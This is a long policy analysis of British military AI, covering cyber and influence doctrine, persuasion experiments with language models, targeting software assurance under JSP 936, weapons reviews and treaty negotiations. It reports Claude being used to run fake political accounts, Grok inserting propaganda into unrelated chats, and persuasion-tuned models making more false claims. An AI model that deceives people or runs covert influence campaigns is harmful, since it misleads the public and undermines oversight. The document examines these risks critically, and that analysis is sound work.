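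The government has published more about the doctrine of the National Cyber Force, which it created in 2020 from staff of the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies. The force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes a "doctrine of cognitive effect", under which the force aims to change an adversary's behaviour by exploiting their dependence on digital technology. It might block communications at a critical moment, or make commanders doubt the data on their screens. For example, a commander who finds one false entry in a supply database may stop trusting the rest of it.

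The force often prefers to make a system work badly for a period rather than shut it down, because an adversary can quickly replace a dead system. It also contacts hostile people directly online and covertly exposes information about them. It promises that its operations will be "accountable, precise and calibrated" and its capabilities predictable and controllable. It works under warrants and ministerial approval.

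Secrecy makes those promises hard to test. The force does not normally admit to its operations, and sometimes it does not want the target to realise that one happened. It also concedes that results are difficult to measure. Staff can see that a server has stopped, but they may not know whether this changed what the enemy did.

DW proposes replacing precision with proportionality as a principle. Operators would receive limits on what counts as proportionate, and could then use autonomous tools that switch from a planned target to a fleeting one within those limits. There is a good practical reason for this, since a defender can patch a weakness within hours and waste months of planning. But while a planner who has studied a server knows who else relies on it, nobody will have checked this for the next server the tool finds, which might also host a clinic's records. The proposal is not government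 policy.

### Choosing between a missile and a message

The Digital Targeting Web is meant to bring these tools into the same process as missiles and shells. RUSI says it covers cyber, electronic warfare and information operations against both physical and non-physical targets. In its Challenge Book for industry, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for software that automatically finds vulnerabilities in complex systems and proposes ways to exploit them.

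The ministry illustrates this with a scenario about a resurgent terrorist group in the Levant. The software presents kinetic and non-kinetic options, including ways to degrade the group's networks or influence its members. It compares their effects and helps users choose "the most impactful course of action" as efficiently as possible. Users still make the choice, but the ministry does not repeat the requirements to keep humans in the loop and stay within the legal framework for targeting. Those appear under a different item in the same challenge, on teaming people with AI.

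A fair comparison of a message and a bomb would be hard to build, because NATO's agreed method for estimating side effects covers only physical damage. If the software counts a message's unestimated side effects as zero, the message will look harmless. If it discounts uncertain benefits heavily, the bomb will look more dependable. Either way, a design choice that the commander may never see could determine the ranking. The screen should at least show which figures are measured and which are guesses.

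### How persuasive is AI?

Language models have been very persuasive in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. A version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up to one of their three experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

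Personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average, so AI can be persuasive without personal information about each person. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A military team that tunes software purely to persuade should therefore expect more falsehoods, even if it doesn't ask for them. Poorer states and private groups could also do such tuning, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* notes that it can make very small models as persuasive as huge commercial ones.

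*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for campaign videos of a minute or less. However, a typical conversation ran to seven turns, so the chatbots also had more of people's attention.

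Military planners care more about what people do than what they think. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and measured whether they signed a real petition. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, with the effect concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so an influence team that tested its messages by asking people's opinions could choose messages that were less effective at changing behaviour.

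All these participants were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary life. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, and for eight weeks one group's version subtly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. In a ballot on the policy, the estimated shift would have been 1 percentage point for the stealth group, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21 points for the other group. Four in ten people in the stealth group never had a conversation in which the subject came up.

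So the hard part is getting people to listen. That should be even harder with enemy soldiers, who have good reason to distrust strangers online. But an army, unlike a chatbot company, can jam other channels until only its own broadcast is left, and it can make a message seem true. An article in Small Wars Journal describes using leaflets and posts to tell soldiers that their commanders have abandoned them, while shelling them "to make the abandonment feel real". No experiment described here tested persuasion under those conditions.

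### Campaigns outside the laboratory

In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. The model wrote posts and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. People set the political aims and the AI handled the daily tactics, roughly the division of labour a military influence cell might want.

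A month later, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. The episode showed that whoever controls a popular chatbot's instructions can put a message in front of many people at once, though the insertions were so clumsy that users noticed immediately. Neither case is good evidence of how many minds such campaigns change, but in both, software selected when and to whom to deliver a political message without a person approving each delivery.

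### Limits for messages and signals

Limits on target type, area and time suit a loitering munition, but they need to be adapted for influence, cyber and electronic operations, which have no blast radius. The table shows one way to do this.

| Limit | Messages | Jamming and cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Audience or target | Soldiers of one brigade, but not their families | A military network, but not the civilian one beside it |
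| Truthfulness | Which claims may be false, and whom the sender may impersonate | Which data operators may falsify |
| Reach | Number of accounts and recipients | Area, frequencies and connected systems |
| Duration | A date when accounts and chats close | A switch-off time, or code that expires |
| Spill-over | Civilians and British readers who may see the message | Hospitals and emergency services that share the network |
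| Reversibility | A correction that reaches the same people | A backup or key that restores the service |

Approving every message is realistic for a leaflet but not for conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected more than 91,000 persuasive dialogues, which lasted nine minutes on average. One person supervising that many live, one at a time, would need over 13,000 hours. Checking a small sample is likely to miss rare unlawful messages. If one message in 1,000 is unlawful and an officer reads 100 out of 10,000, the officer has only about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the ten unlawful messages.

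People therefore have to control conversations mostly through limits that they set beforehand and software enforces. Some limits can be absolute, such as a ban on posing as a medic or offering a truce. A second program could check each message against the limits before it goes out, and an officer could review doubtful messages and stop the whole campaign if a pattern looked wrong.

The limit on spill-over is the hardest for planners to enforce. A false report that an enemy front has collapsed, written for enemy soldiers in their own language, could appear in British newspapers by the evening. The government would then have deceived its own voters, perhaps about a war that Parliament was debating. Restricting a message by language, platform and place reduces this risk but does not remove it. Keeping to the truth reduces it further, because a true message does less damage when it reaches the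 wrong people.

Operations usually ranked as less forceful are not always easier to reverse either. A chapter in the collection edited by MacColl and colleagues describes calibrated operations as, among other things, "reversible where possible". A jammed radio works again when the jamming stops, but a false belief can outlast the message that caused it, and the people who hold it may never see the correction. By that standard, a deceptive message can deserve closer scrutiny than an hour of jamming.

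### A jammed tower and a later strike

The National Cyber Force says that its operations can enable a partner to act in the physical world. A non-lethal operation can therefore affect a decision to use lethal force, as in the following invented case.

A British force is looking for an enemy headquarters near a village of 300 people. At noon, software recommends jamming the village's only mobile phone tower because enemy officers use it. An officer agrees. The jamming is temporary, damages nothing and is not an attack. At half past twelve, a different team uses its own software to text the residents, telling them to leave by four o'clock. The system records 300 messages as sent, but almost none arrive because the tower is jammed.

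People on one hill outside the village can still get a phone signal from another tower. By three o'clock there are 40 phones on the hill, 10 belonging to enemy officers trying to reach their units and 30 to villagers trying to reach their relatives. The targeting software has learned that a sudden cluster of phones, some of them known military handsets, usually marks a headquarters. It was right nine times out of ten in trials, but those trials didn't include a jammed tower. The software estimates civilian harm at close to zero because the record shows that residents were told to leave.

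The commander sees a likely headquarters, confirmed military handsets and hardly any civilians, and approves the strike at ten past four.

People approved the jamming, the messages and the strike, so under the formal test the force has not used an autonomous weapon. Each record is accurate but incomplete. The messages were sent and the phones are on the hill, but British actions produced the pattern that the software mistook for a headquarters. They also stopped the warning that the harm estimate relied on. More time would not help the commander much unless the commander knew about the tower.

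A better-designed system could catch this. The strike screen could list every recent British action that might have affected what it shows, and the software could treat a warning as received only when a drone had seen people leave. One officer could be answerable for the whole sequence. The force could also stop jamming for 20 minutes so that the warnings arrive, though enemy officers would also be able to use their phones again. The Digital Targeting Web might make such checks easier, because it is supposed to connect the systems used for jamming, messages and strikes, but it will also make operations that combine them faster and more common.

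### Should control be lighter?

There is a sensible case for lighter control of non-kinetic operations. A mistaken message or hour of jamming usually does far less harm than a mistaken missile strike, and people can often put it right. Non-kinetic action can also save lives when it replaces a strike, as when a force jams a headquarters near civilians instead of shelling it. If staff needed the same approvals for both, they would have less reason to choose the less harmful option. Velez and colleagues' results add to this case, since eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed anyone's mind.

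In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Verity Coyle of Amnesty International challenged the idea that lethality is the measure of danger. She gave the example of a swarm that kills nobody but immobilises people and automates surveillance, which she said could be "highly oppressive". Small effects can also add up. If a campaign reached a million people and changed the behaviour of one in a hundred, that would be 10,000 people, and nobody could identify them afterwards. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a misleading message leaves no physical damage to investigate.

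Supporters of lighter control also cannot argue both that AI messages are fairly harmless because they hardly influence anyone and that they are a good substitute for a missile. If the messages work well enough to make a garrison surrender, they are powerful enough to need proper control.

Lighter human control is easiest to justify for a truthful message to enemy soldiers or a short burst of jamming on a purely military frequency. One officer could approve a whole campaign of that kind in advance. Lighter control is hard to justify where an operation relies on impersonation, could reach the British public or involves a network that civilians depend on. It cannot be justified where the result will help someone decide whom to strike, because a mistake could then lead to a strike on the wrong people.

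## Who checks that British forces keep to the line?

The Ministry of Defence carries out almost every check on its own targeting software and publishes very little of what it finds. Its rules are fairly demanding on paper. They require a risk assessment, legal advice, testing and monitoring, and staff must withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably. But outsiders cannot tell how often these rules have stopped a project.

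The table traces a hypothetical tool from idea to use. The tool finds rocket launchers in drone video and recommends which gun should fire at each one. The army calls it decision support because an officer approves every strike.

| Stage | Check | Who does it | What can stop the tool | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Legal advice and ethical risk assessment | Project team and ministry lawyers | Whoever must approve the risk refuses | The rules, but not the assessment |
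| Development | Tests of accuracy, safety and security | Engineers, suppliers and a separate verification team | The evidence is too weak for the risk owner to accept | General standards, but not results |
| Before service | Legal review, if the tool counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare | Military lawyers | They find that its use would be unlawful | Usually nothing |
| In service | Monitoring, and new tests after updates | The unit that uses it | Senior staff order its withdrawal | A general annual overview at most |
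| Each strike | Check of the target and the expected harm | Commander and legal adviser | The commander refuses the strike | Usually nothing |
| After a strike | Damage assessment, and an investigation if something went wrong | Targeting staff, or service police if they suspect a crime | Senior staff suspend the tool | Occasional statements |

### Principles and risk ratings

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, turns the five ethical principles of the 2022 statement into instructions for staff. For the launcher tool, they would mean roughly this:

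- Human-centricity: the team assesses how the tool would affect everyone concerned, including enemy crews and nearby civilians.
- Responsibility: named people answer for the tool at each stage, and the team defines how people control it.
- Understanding: the people who use the tool know enough about how it works and where it fails.
- Bias and harm mitigation: the team looks for skewed errors, such as a tendency to mistake farm lorries for launchers.
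- Reliability: tests show that the tool works, copes with unexpected inputs and resists tampering.

JSP 936 explicitly covers decision support, so all of this applies to the launcher tool. The team must also record where people exercise "context-appropriate human involvement" in each agreed use of the tool, and who is accountable. If the army later wants to use the tool in a city instead of open country, the team must reassess both. The record is the nearest thing to a direct check on the exclusion, because someone has to explain what the undefined phrase means for a particular system, but the ministry doesn't publish these records.

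It also does not keep a list of forbidden systems. It thinks that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and that most concepts could eventually pass. The process is therefore designed mainly to attach conditions to projects, though JSP 936 forbids using AI where its behaviour is too hard to assure.

Each use of AI receives a risk rating based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A critical risk goes to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. A major risk goes to a body that oversees defence as a whole, such as the committee that approves investments. The army can approve moderate and minor risks itself.

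The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. The team might count the officer's approval as a safeguard. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If officers stop 49, one gets through and the risk may look tolerable. If they stop 35, about the rate estimated earlier for West Point cadets, 15 get through. A team that assumed, without testing, that officers would stop 49 could give a dangerous tool a moderate rating, and ministers might never hear of it.

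### The officers responsible

The army, the navy and 15 other defence organisations each have a responsible AI senior officer, who must ensure that the organisation has proper ways to assess AI and report problems. Each organisation sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement supported by auditable evidence.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on these officers' work said that they do not test or certify systems and that local staff manage most risks. It described the ministry's progress as "at a formative stage" and named a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. It did not disclose how many systems the organisations had assessed, how they had rated them or whether anyone had stopped one.

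JSP 936 came with a warning that it was in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe one of these tools, a toolkit that begins with a quick triage and links the result to the approval levels. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams produced with the ministry's research laboratory, the toolkit is not available to the public, so outsiders cannot see which answers would move a project from a moderate rating to a major one.

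PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow analysed the text of the directive's requirements in 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. They consider JSP 936 a sound foundation that still needs better methods and guidance. Their textual analysis suggests where projects may struggle but doesn't show how often they do.

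### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In the UK, military lawyers carry out these reviews, and the Ministry of Defence does not normally publish them. A review could, for example, block the adoption of a loitering munition if its software could not tell military vehicles from civilian ones in the places where forces planned to use it.

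It is less clear whether the launcher tool needs a review. The duty covers methods of warfare as well as objects, and a headquarters that starts choosing hundreds of targets a day from software recommendations has arguably adopted a new method, even if its guns are the same as before. The case against a review is that the tool has no warhead, and that commanders also choose targets using maps and binoculars, which nobody reviews. A rule covering every program that informs an attack would also cover weather forecasts.

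The most sensible reading is that software needs a review if its output normally determines what forces attack, as when an officer sees only a symbol and a score. On this reading, a program that schedules fuel deliveries would not need one. Reviewing only the gun would miss the part of the system most likely to make the attack unlawful.

Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires legal advice at the start of every AI project and at relevant later stages. This covers more software than Article 36 does, but a lawyer's advice on a project plan could be much less thorough than a weapons review.

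Australia offers a partial precedent. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes how the makers of Athena AI, which supports targeting decisions, worked with the firm International Weapons Review on an assurance framework and on compliance with the Australian targeting process. Specialists can evidently examine such software, but a company's work with consultants does not replace a government's own legal finding.

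Lawyers reviewing a decision-support tool would also need to set conditions for its use, such as a minimum time per target, a maximum age for images and the kinds of terrain in which the test results apply. The usual yes-or-no answer would not be enough, because hardly any such tool is unlawful in all circumstances. A careful officer with plenty of time could use even a poor one lawfully.

### Tests, and what happens after an update

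Engineers must test AI across the conditions in which forces will use it, including unusual cases, and show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. They must also keep separate data for the final checks, so that the software cannot pass by memorising its training examples.

JSP 936 allows a project team to argue that AI is acceptable if the risk is no greater than with the people or equipment it replaces. That comparison is reasonable for planning a lorry's route, but it can mislead in targeting because software also increases the number of decisions. If staff choose 20 targets a day and get 2 per cent wrong, they make two mistakes every five days. Software with the same error rate that chooses 500 a day makes 50 mistakes in the same period.

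Safety regulators deal with a different part of the problem. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) gives guidance on AI in safety-related systems, such as those that influence an aircraft's flight path. A drone that flies reliably could satisfy a safety regulator and still attack the wrong vehicle.

Updates create the hardest problem for all these checks. Suppose lawyers approve the launcher tool in September, and in October engineers retrain it on Ukrainian data to recognise a new type of launcher. It now finds more launchers but also flags fuel tankers. JSP 936 requires engineers to test old behaviour as well as new after an update, which should reveal the change if the tests include tankers. But the legal paragraphs do not require a fresh review of each version. If a review took three months and engineers updated the tool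 every week, about a dozen new versions would appear before the lawyers had finished reviewing the first.

Software that learns during an operation is harder to check because there may be no fixed version to examine. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that existing certification frameworks assume deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and that conditions in the field can undermine arguments based only on tests. Agentic AI, which can plan and carry out several steps by itself, also makes testing harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists repeatable behaviour, stable objectives and up-to-date evidence among the testing assumptions that such systems challenge.

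Lawyers could approve a set of limits for the launcher tool instead of a single version. Engineers could then update it freely as long as it looked only for the same types of target, kept its error rate below a set level and ran in the same kind of terrain. Any update outside those limits would go back to the lawyers. For software that learns in the field, an automatic check would have to switch off the learning if the software went outside the limits.

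### Legal advisers and investigations

The Protocol also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. An adviser in a targeting cell can warn that a strike looks unlawful, but the commander decides. The adviser may also rely on the same screen as everyone else. If it shows a tanker as a launcher, the adviser may correctly say that launchers are lawful targets without catching the mistake.

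Two safeguards in JSP 936 would help here. When AI gives advice, staff should identify other sources of information and where they came from. When AI supports an important or risky decision, a subject expert should check its output. But both safeguards are worded with "should", which the Ministry of Defence uses for recommended practice, rather than "must", which it uses for obligations.

If civilians die, investigators need to establish what the officer saw and why the software recommended the target. The ministry accepts that an individual decision by a machine learning system can be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to show the system's overall level of risk. Testing may be enough to decide whether to buy a tool, but an investigation concerns one decision. If a recommendation cannot be explained, investigators need a saved copy of the software version in use, the images it received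 and a record of the officer's actions. They could then rerun the images on the saved copy to see whether the error recurs.

British forces sometimes find their own mistakes. In May 2018 the Defence Secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that a British drone strike in Syria that March had probably killed a civilian whose motorbike entered the strike area at the last moment. Analysts had concluded this after examining the available evidence. They will find this kind of error more easily than a wrong database entry, because a motorbike can appear on video, while footage of a building may not show that staff wrongly recorded it as military.

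*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without a systematic record, nobody can compare British strikes that used AI with similar ones that did not, a comparison that was also missing in Somalia.

### The ethics panel and its successor

From 2021, the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel let outside experts, including critics, question officials. The ministry says the panel meets "several times a year" and has no power to make decisions. It held its tenth meeting on 19 February 2025 and its eleventh more than nine months later, on 3 December.

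At their 90-minute December meeting, members discussed the risks of decision support in targeting. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that they wanted people to have better ways to disagree with a machine. They also warned that software used well before the targeting decision can have "invisible" but significant effects on it, and suggested that future doctrine address how to trace those effects. For example, an early program might select which villages a drone films, and so determine which vehicles the launcher tool can analyse.

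Members asked to meet more often, and the chair said that officials would plan regular meetings, but the panel did not meet again. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The new group had not met by November 2026, so neither body could challenge policy while ministers were discussing how to take people out of the loop and preparing the Defence Investment Plan. The new group may yet include ethicists, so it is too early to take its name as a sign that the ministry prefers experts to ethics, as Drone Wars UK does.

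Over the same months, the ministry set up an AI taskforce to speed up adoption. Drone Wars UK puts the taskforce's budget at £100 million and quotes ministers as granting it "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear from this wording whether the exemptions cover any ethical checks. The ministry could not exempt the taskforce from Article 36, which is a treaty obligation.

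### Parliament and freedom of information

Parliamentary questions have produced some of the clearest recent statements of policy. In answer to one, Luke Pollard extended the requirement for human involvement to targeting software. But ministers can answer most questions by repeating the official formula. MPs might learn more by asking for numbers that would reveal very little to an enemy, such as how many targeting tools the ministry has rated critical and how many it has withdrawn.

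The Lords committee on AI in weapons was temporary and closed after it reported, so it could not press the government on its reply. The Commons Defence Committee is permanent and can call witnesses, but its main inquiry into military AI was about skills and industrial capacity. The APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025) records a session at which six witnesses, including an RAF officer and a military ethicist, gave evidence on AI-enabled weapons. All-party parliamentary groups like this one are informal and cannot compel anyone to attend.

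Parliament has a committee that reads secret papers about the intelligence agencies, but no equivalent for military operations. MPs can therefore examine the policy on human control but not whether a particular headquarters followed it.

Freedom of information requests have had mixed results. In *Military AI* (2023), Drone Wars UK published ethics panel papers that it had obtained through a request, after the ministry had refused to publish the panel's minutes and reports. The papers showed that independent members had repeatedly asked for more openness, and the ministry now publishes the minutes. A request for the full targeting policy, JSP 900, failed at a tribunal in 2024. The law also excludes all information about the special forces, however strong the public interest. Requests work better for finding out how officials make policy than what happened in a strike.

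### Suppliers and dependence on the United States

A company has a kind of check that Parliament lacks, because it can restrict how customers use its AI. It might, for instance, forbid them to use its model to select people as targets. But a company can change its terms whenever a contract allows, and it answers to its shareholders rather than to British voters. It may also be unable to see what a customer does on a secret network.

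*AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists questions that a government may fail to settle when it awards a contract quickly. They include who may approve new uses, how to monitor subcontractors' compliance and what happens if a tool becomes too important to suspend. Such dependence could make it harder to fulfil the duty in JSP 936 to halt an unsafe system. If a headquarters has lost the staff who used to do the work by hand, its commander may keep using a faulty tool because switching it off looks more dangerous.

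The number of suppliers makes checking harder. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) values the purchasing framework behind the army's ASGARD decision support at £900 million, with 26 suppliers under contract. The UK Ministry of Defence has acknowledged a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. Without them, one supplier might have to report every change to its model while another could update its software without telling anyone.

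Several important suppliers are American. In September 2025 the government agreed a partnership worth up to £750 million with Palantir, the company behind the Maven software used at Minab. Cole and Wilkinson report fears in Westminster of a "kill switch", with which the United States could turn off technology that British forces depend on. A less obvious risk is that an American company changes a model and the ministry lacks the access to work out why the model's recommendations are different. JSP 936 requires British officials to satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets UK policy, but they may have to rely on the supplier's evidence.

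### The ministry's case

The ministry considers existing law and procedures sufficient. It says in JSP 936 that it has "robust practices and processes" for obeying the law and is applying them to AI, and it tells its organisations not to create duplicate processes. This is sensible, because artillery officers and military lawyers know far more about how attacks go wrong than a new AI inspector would, and two sets of reviewers might each assume that the other had checked something.

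Secrecy also has a sound purpose. If the ministry revealed that the launcher tool could not see through a certain type of camouflage net, the enemy would know to buy that net. Details of British delegation rules or response times could be just as useful to an opponent.

But this argument justifies withholding test results and tactics, not the fact that a check took place. The ministry could say that the launcher tool had passed a weapons review, give the tool's risk rating and describe what the officer must do before a strike, all without revealing a weakness. It already publishes JSP 936, with references to internal policies removed.

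Another weakness of relying on internal checks is that most of the people who can refuse a tool work for an organisation whose leaders want it quickly. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a Ministry of Defence letter to all staff in June, the Defence Secretary and senior officials asked for a "cultural shift to move away from scepticism". They meant the everyday use of AI, and they also promised to develop a legal and ethical framework. But the letter also went to anyone who might consider halting a popular project, and the targeting programme's own principle is that safeguards must not constrain tempo.

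### What reforms would catch

The ministry plans to work with the AI Security Institute, a government body, on ways to evaluate any supplier's model quickly, and it could build on this work to carry out the mandatory testing that Cole and Wilkinson want. Private testers could also do it, but Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found limits on both the supply of such services and the demand for them. Whoever runs the tests should test the officers as well as the software, using the planted errors described earlier.

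The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested in 2022 that the ministry consider the "three lines" model common in private companies. Under this model, the team that runs a project manages its risks, a separate group supervises the team, and auditors independent of both check their work. JSP 936 provides the first two lines in some form. It recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for large or risky projects.

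The table compares these ideas with three others: publishing summaries of legal reviews, recording civilian harm and putting the exclusion into law.

| Reform | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests, repeated after updates | Recognition errors, and officers who approve bad recommendations | Conditions that nobody thought to test, and errors in target databases |
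| Independent audit | Missing assessments and ratings that are too low | A bad decision in a single strike |
| Published summaries of reviews | Tools that never had a review, and vague accounts of human involvement | Technical faults in the secret part of the review |
| A record of civilian harm that notes any use of AI | Repeated errors, and false claims that AI saves lives | The first deaths, and harm that nobody reports |
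| A statutory rule | Ministers who loosen the policy without telling Parliament | Hurried approvals that satisfy the wording |

Any of these might have failed to prevent the Minab strike, but an audit that compared target files with recent images would have had the best chance of preventing it.

A statutory rule would make the exclusion hardest to abandon, but its value would depend on its wording. If Parliament enacted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", judges would have to interpret the same undefined words that officials interpret now. Fixed limits on area and time could be too loose for a town and too tight for the open sea. Parliament could instead require the ministry to set limits for each weapon on its targets, area and duration, and to specify which decisions a human must make. The ministry would also have to tell a committee with access to secret papers whenever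 it relaxed these limits or requirements. The law would not need to define a fully autonomous weapon, and ministers could no longer relax the rules one weapon at a time without anyone outside the government knowing.

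## What do allies and international law require?

An Act of Parliament would bind British forces but not the allies fighting beside them. Only a treaty could set the same limits for several countries, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. The closest is the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which outlaws anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the soldier who lays one doesn't choose who will set it off.

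### What the law already forbids

The general rules of IHL make some autonomous weapons unlawful even without a treaty about them. They prohibit any weapon that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a weapon fails this test if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and compares using such a weapon to firing blind. It is particularly concerned about software that keeps learning after activation and swarms whose members produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

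A predictable weapon must still comply with the rules on attacks, but lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. If a weapon strikes five vehicles in an afternoon, that might be one attack or five. The ICRC treats each target that the weapon selects and engages as a separate attack, and holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the commander must judge whether every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its use, would be lawful. Nobody could make that judgement for the loitering munition that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours.

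This is the ICRC's interpretation, and governments may reject it. If a government treated the whole flight as one attack, it could weigh the total expected civilian harm against the total military advantage. The advantage gained from four strikes could then justify a fifth that would be disproportionate by itself.

### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that armed forces design or use to target people directly. It would restrict all the others in four ways:

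- They could attack only certain types of target, essentially objects that are military by nature.
- Users would have to limit the duration, area and scale of each operation.
- Forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present.
- People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

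These rules are much more specific than British policy, and an inspector could check compliance with them. But the third restriction may go too far. Taken literally, it would forbid automatic interceptors over a city under drone attack because civilians are present, even though the interceptors are there to protect them. Falling debris could still kill people, so a treaty would need some rule for such cases, but a complete ban would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

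The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before it is widely used. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because a blinding laser is a particular device, whereas engineers can add autonomy to many existing weapons by changing the software. An inspector looking at the outside of a drone could not tell whether they had done so.

The ICRC's paper also leaves out decision support systems and weapons that merely lock on to a target a person has chosen. A treaty with the same scope would not regulate most of the software in the Digital Targeting Web or the terminal guidance common in Ukraine.

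### Two tiers in Geneva

Diplomats at the CCW have worked on a similar structure, the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the design and use of others. Their expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on the text, according to a UN transcript. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters in March, described the planned result as a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations.

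The first tier is narrower than the ICRC's. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 draft would have prohibited using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This wording is as circular as the British exclusion, though the second tier's limits on targets, time and area, described earlier, supply some of the missing content.

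The campaign group Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and thought this unlikely to change soon. Governments that might accept limits on anti-tank munitions may not want to give up weapons that target people, such as sentry guns.

By late 2025 many governments thought the draft was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper to that effect on behalf of 42 CCW members, including France and Germany. The UK did not sign it. The paper called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be legally binding, so a government could sign the paper and still oppose a treaty.

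### Britain's position

The British government has long resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it told the UN that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) to autonomy in weapons. It preferred norms, technical standards and an authoritative statement of how existing law applies.

The government and the ICRC agree that IHL covers every weapon, but they disagree about whether its general rules give commanders and engineers clear enough answers. The government's opposition to a treaty is also harder to explain given its own view that weapons without appropriate human involvement already break the law. A treaty that merely repeated this would place no new restrictions on the UK. New restrictions would come from the details, such as a ban on targeting people or the kind of definition that the government refused to give the Lords.

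Its second argument is that any rules must apply to all the countries likely to develop these weapons, so those countries must take part in the negotiations. The CCW includes Russia and the United States and works by consensus, which the UK calls "crucial". A treaty without Russia would restrain only governments that would probably be more careful anyway.

Britain has, however, given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions under treaties that neither Russia nor the United States has joined. In November 2025 the United Kingdom (2025) promised to keep encouraging other states to join both. But in the same year Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Mine Ban Convention because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the major military powers can therefore change what its members do for decades, but some may leave when they feel threatened.

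The British paper also called the CCW draft the group's best opportunity to make progress. But when an MP asked that month whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty did not answer yes or no, according to Parallel Parliament. He said the CCW was the right forum and that the UK was encouraging agreement on "appropriate norms and standards".

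The campaign group Article 36 accuses the UK of using the CCW to prevent progress. In May 2025, British diplomats helped lead a joint statement at UN talks in New York that called the CCW the best chance of a result. Article 36 believes the statement was meant to stop states from taking the subject elsewhere. Four months later, when states in the CCW called for negotiations, the UK did not join them. The criticism is fair about the effect, but Article 36 is guessing at the motive, and the UK may really believe that a forum without Russia would achieve nothing.

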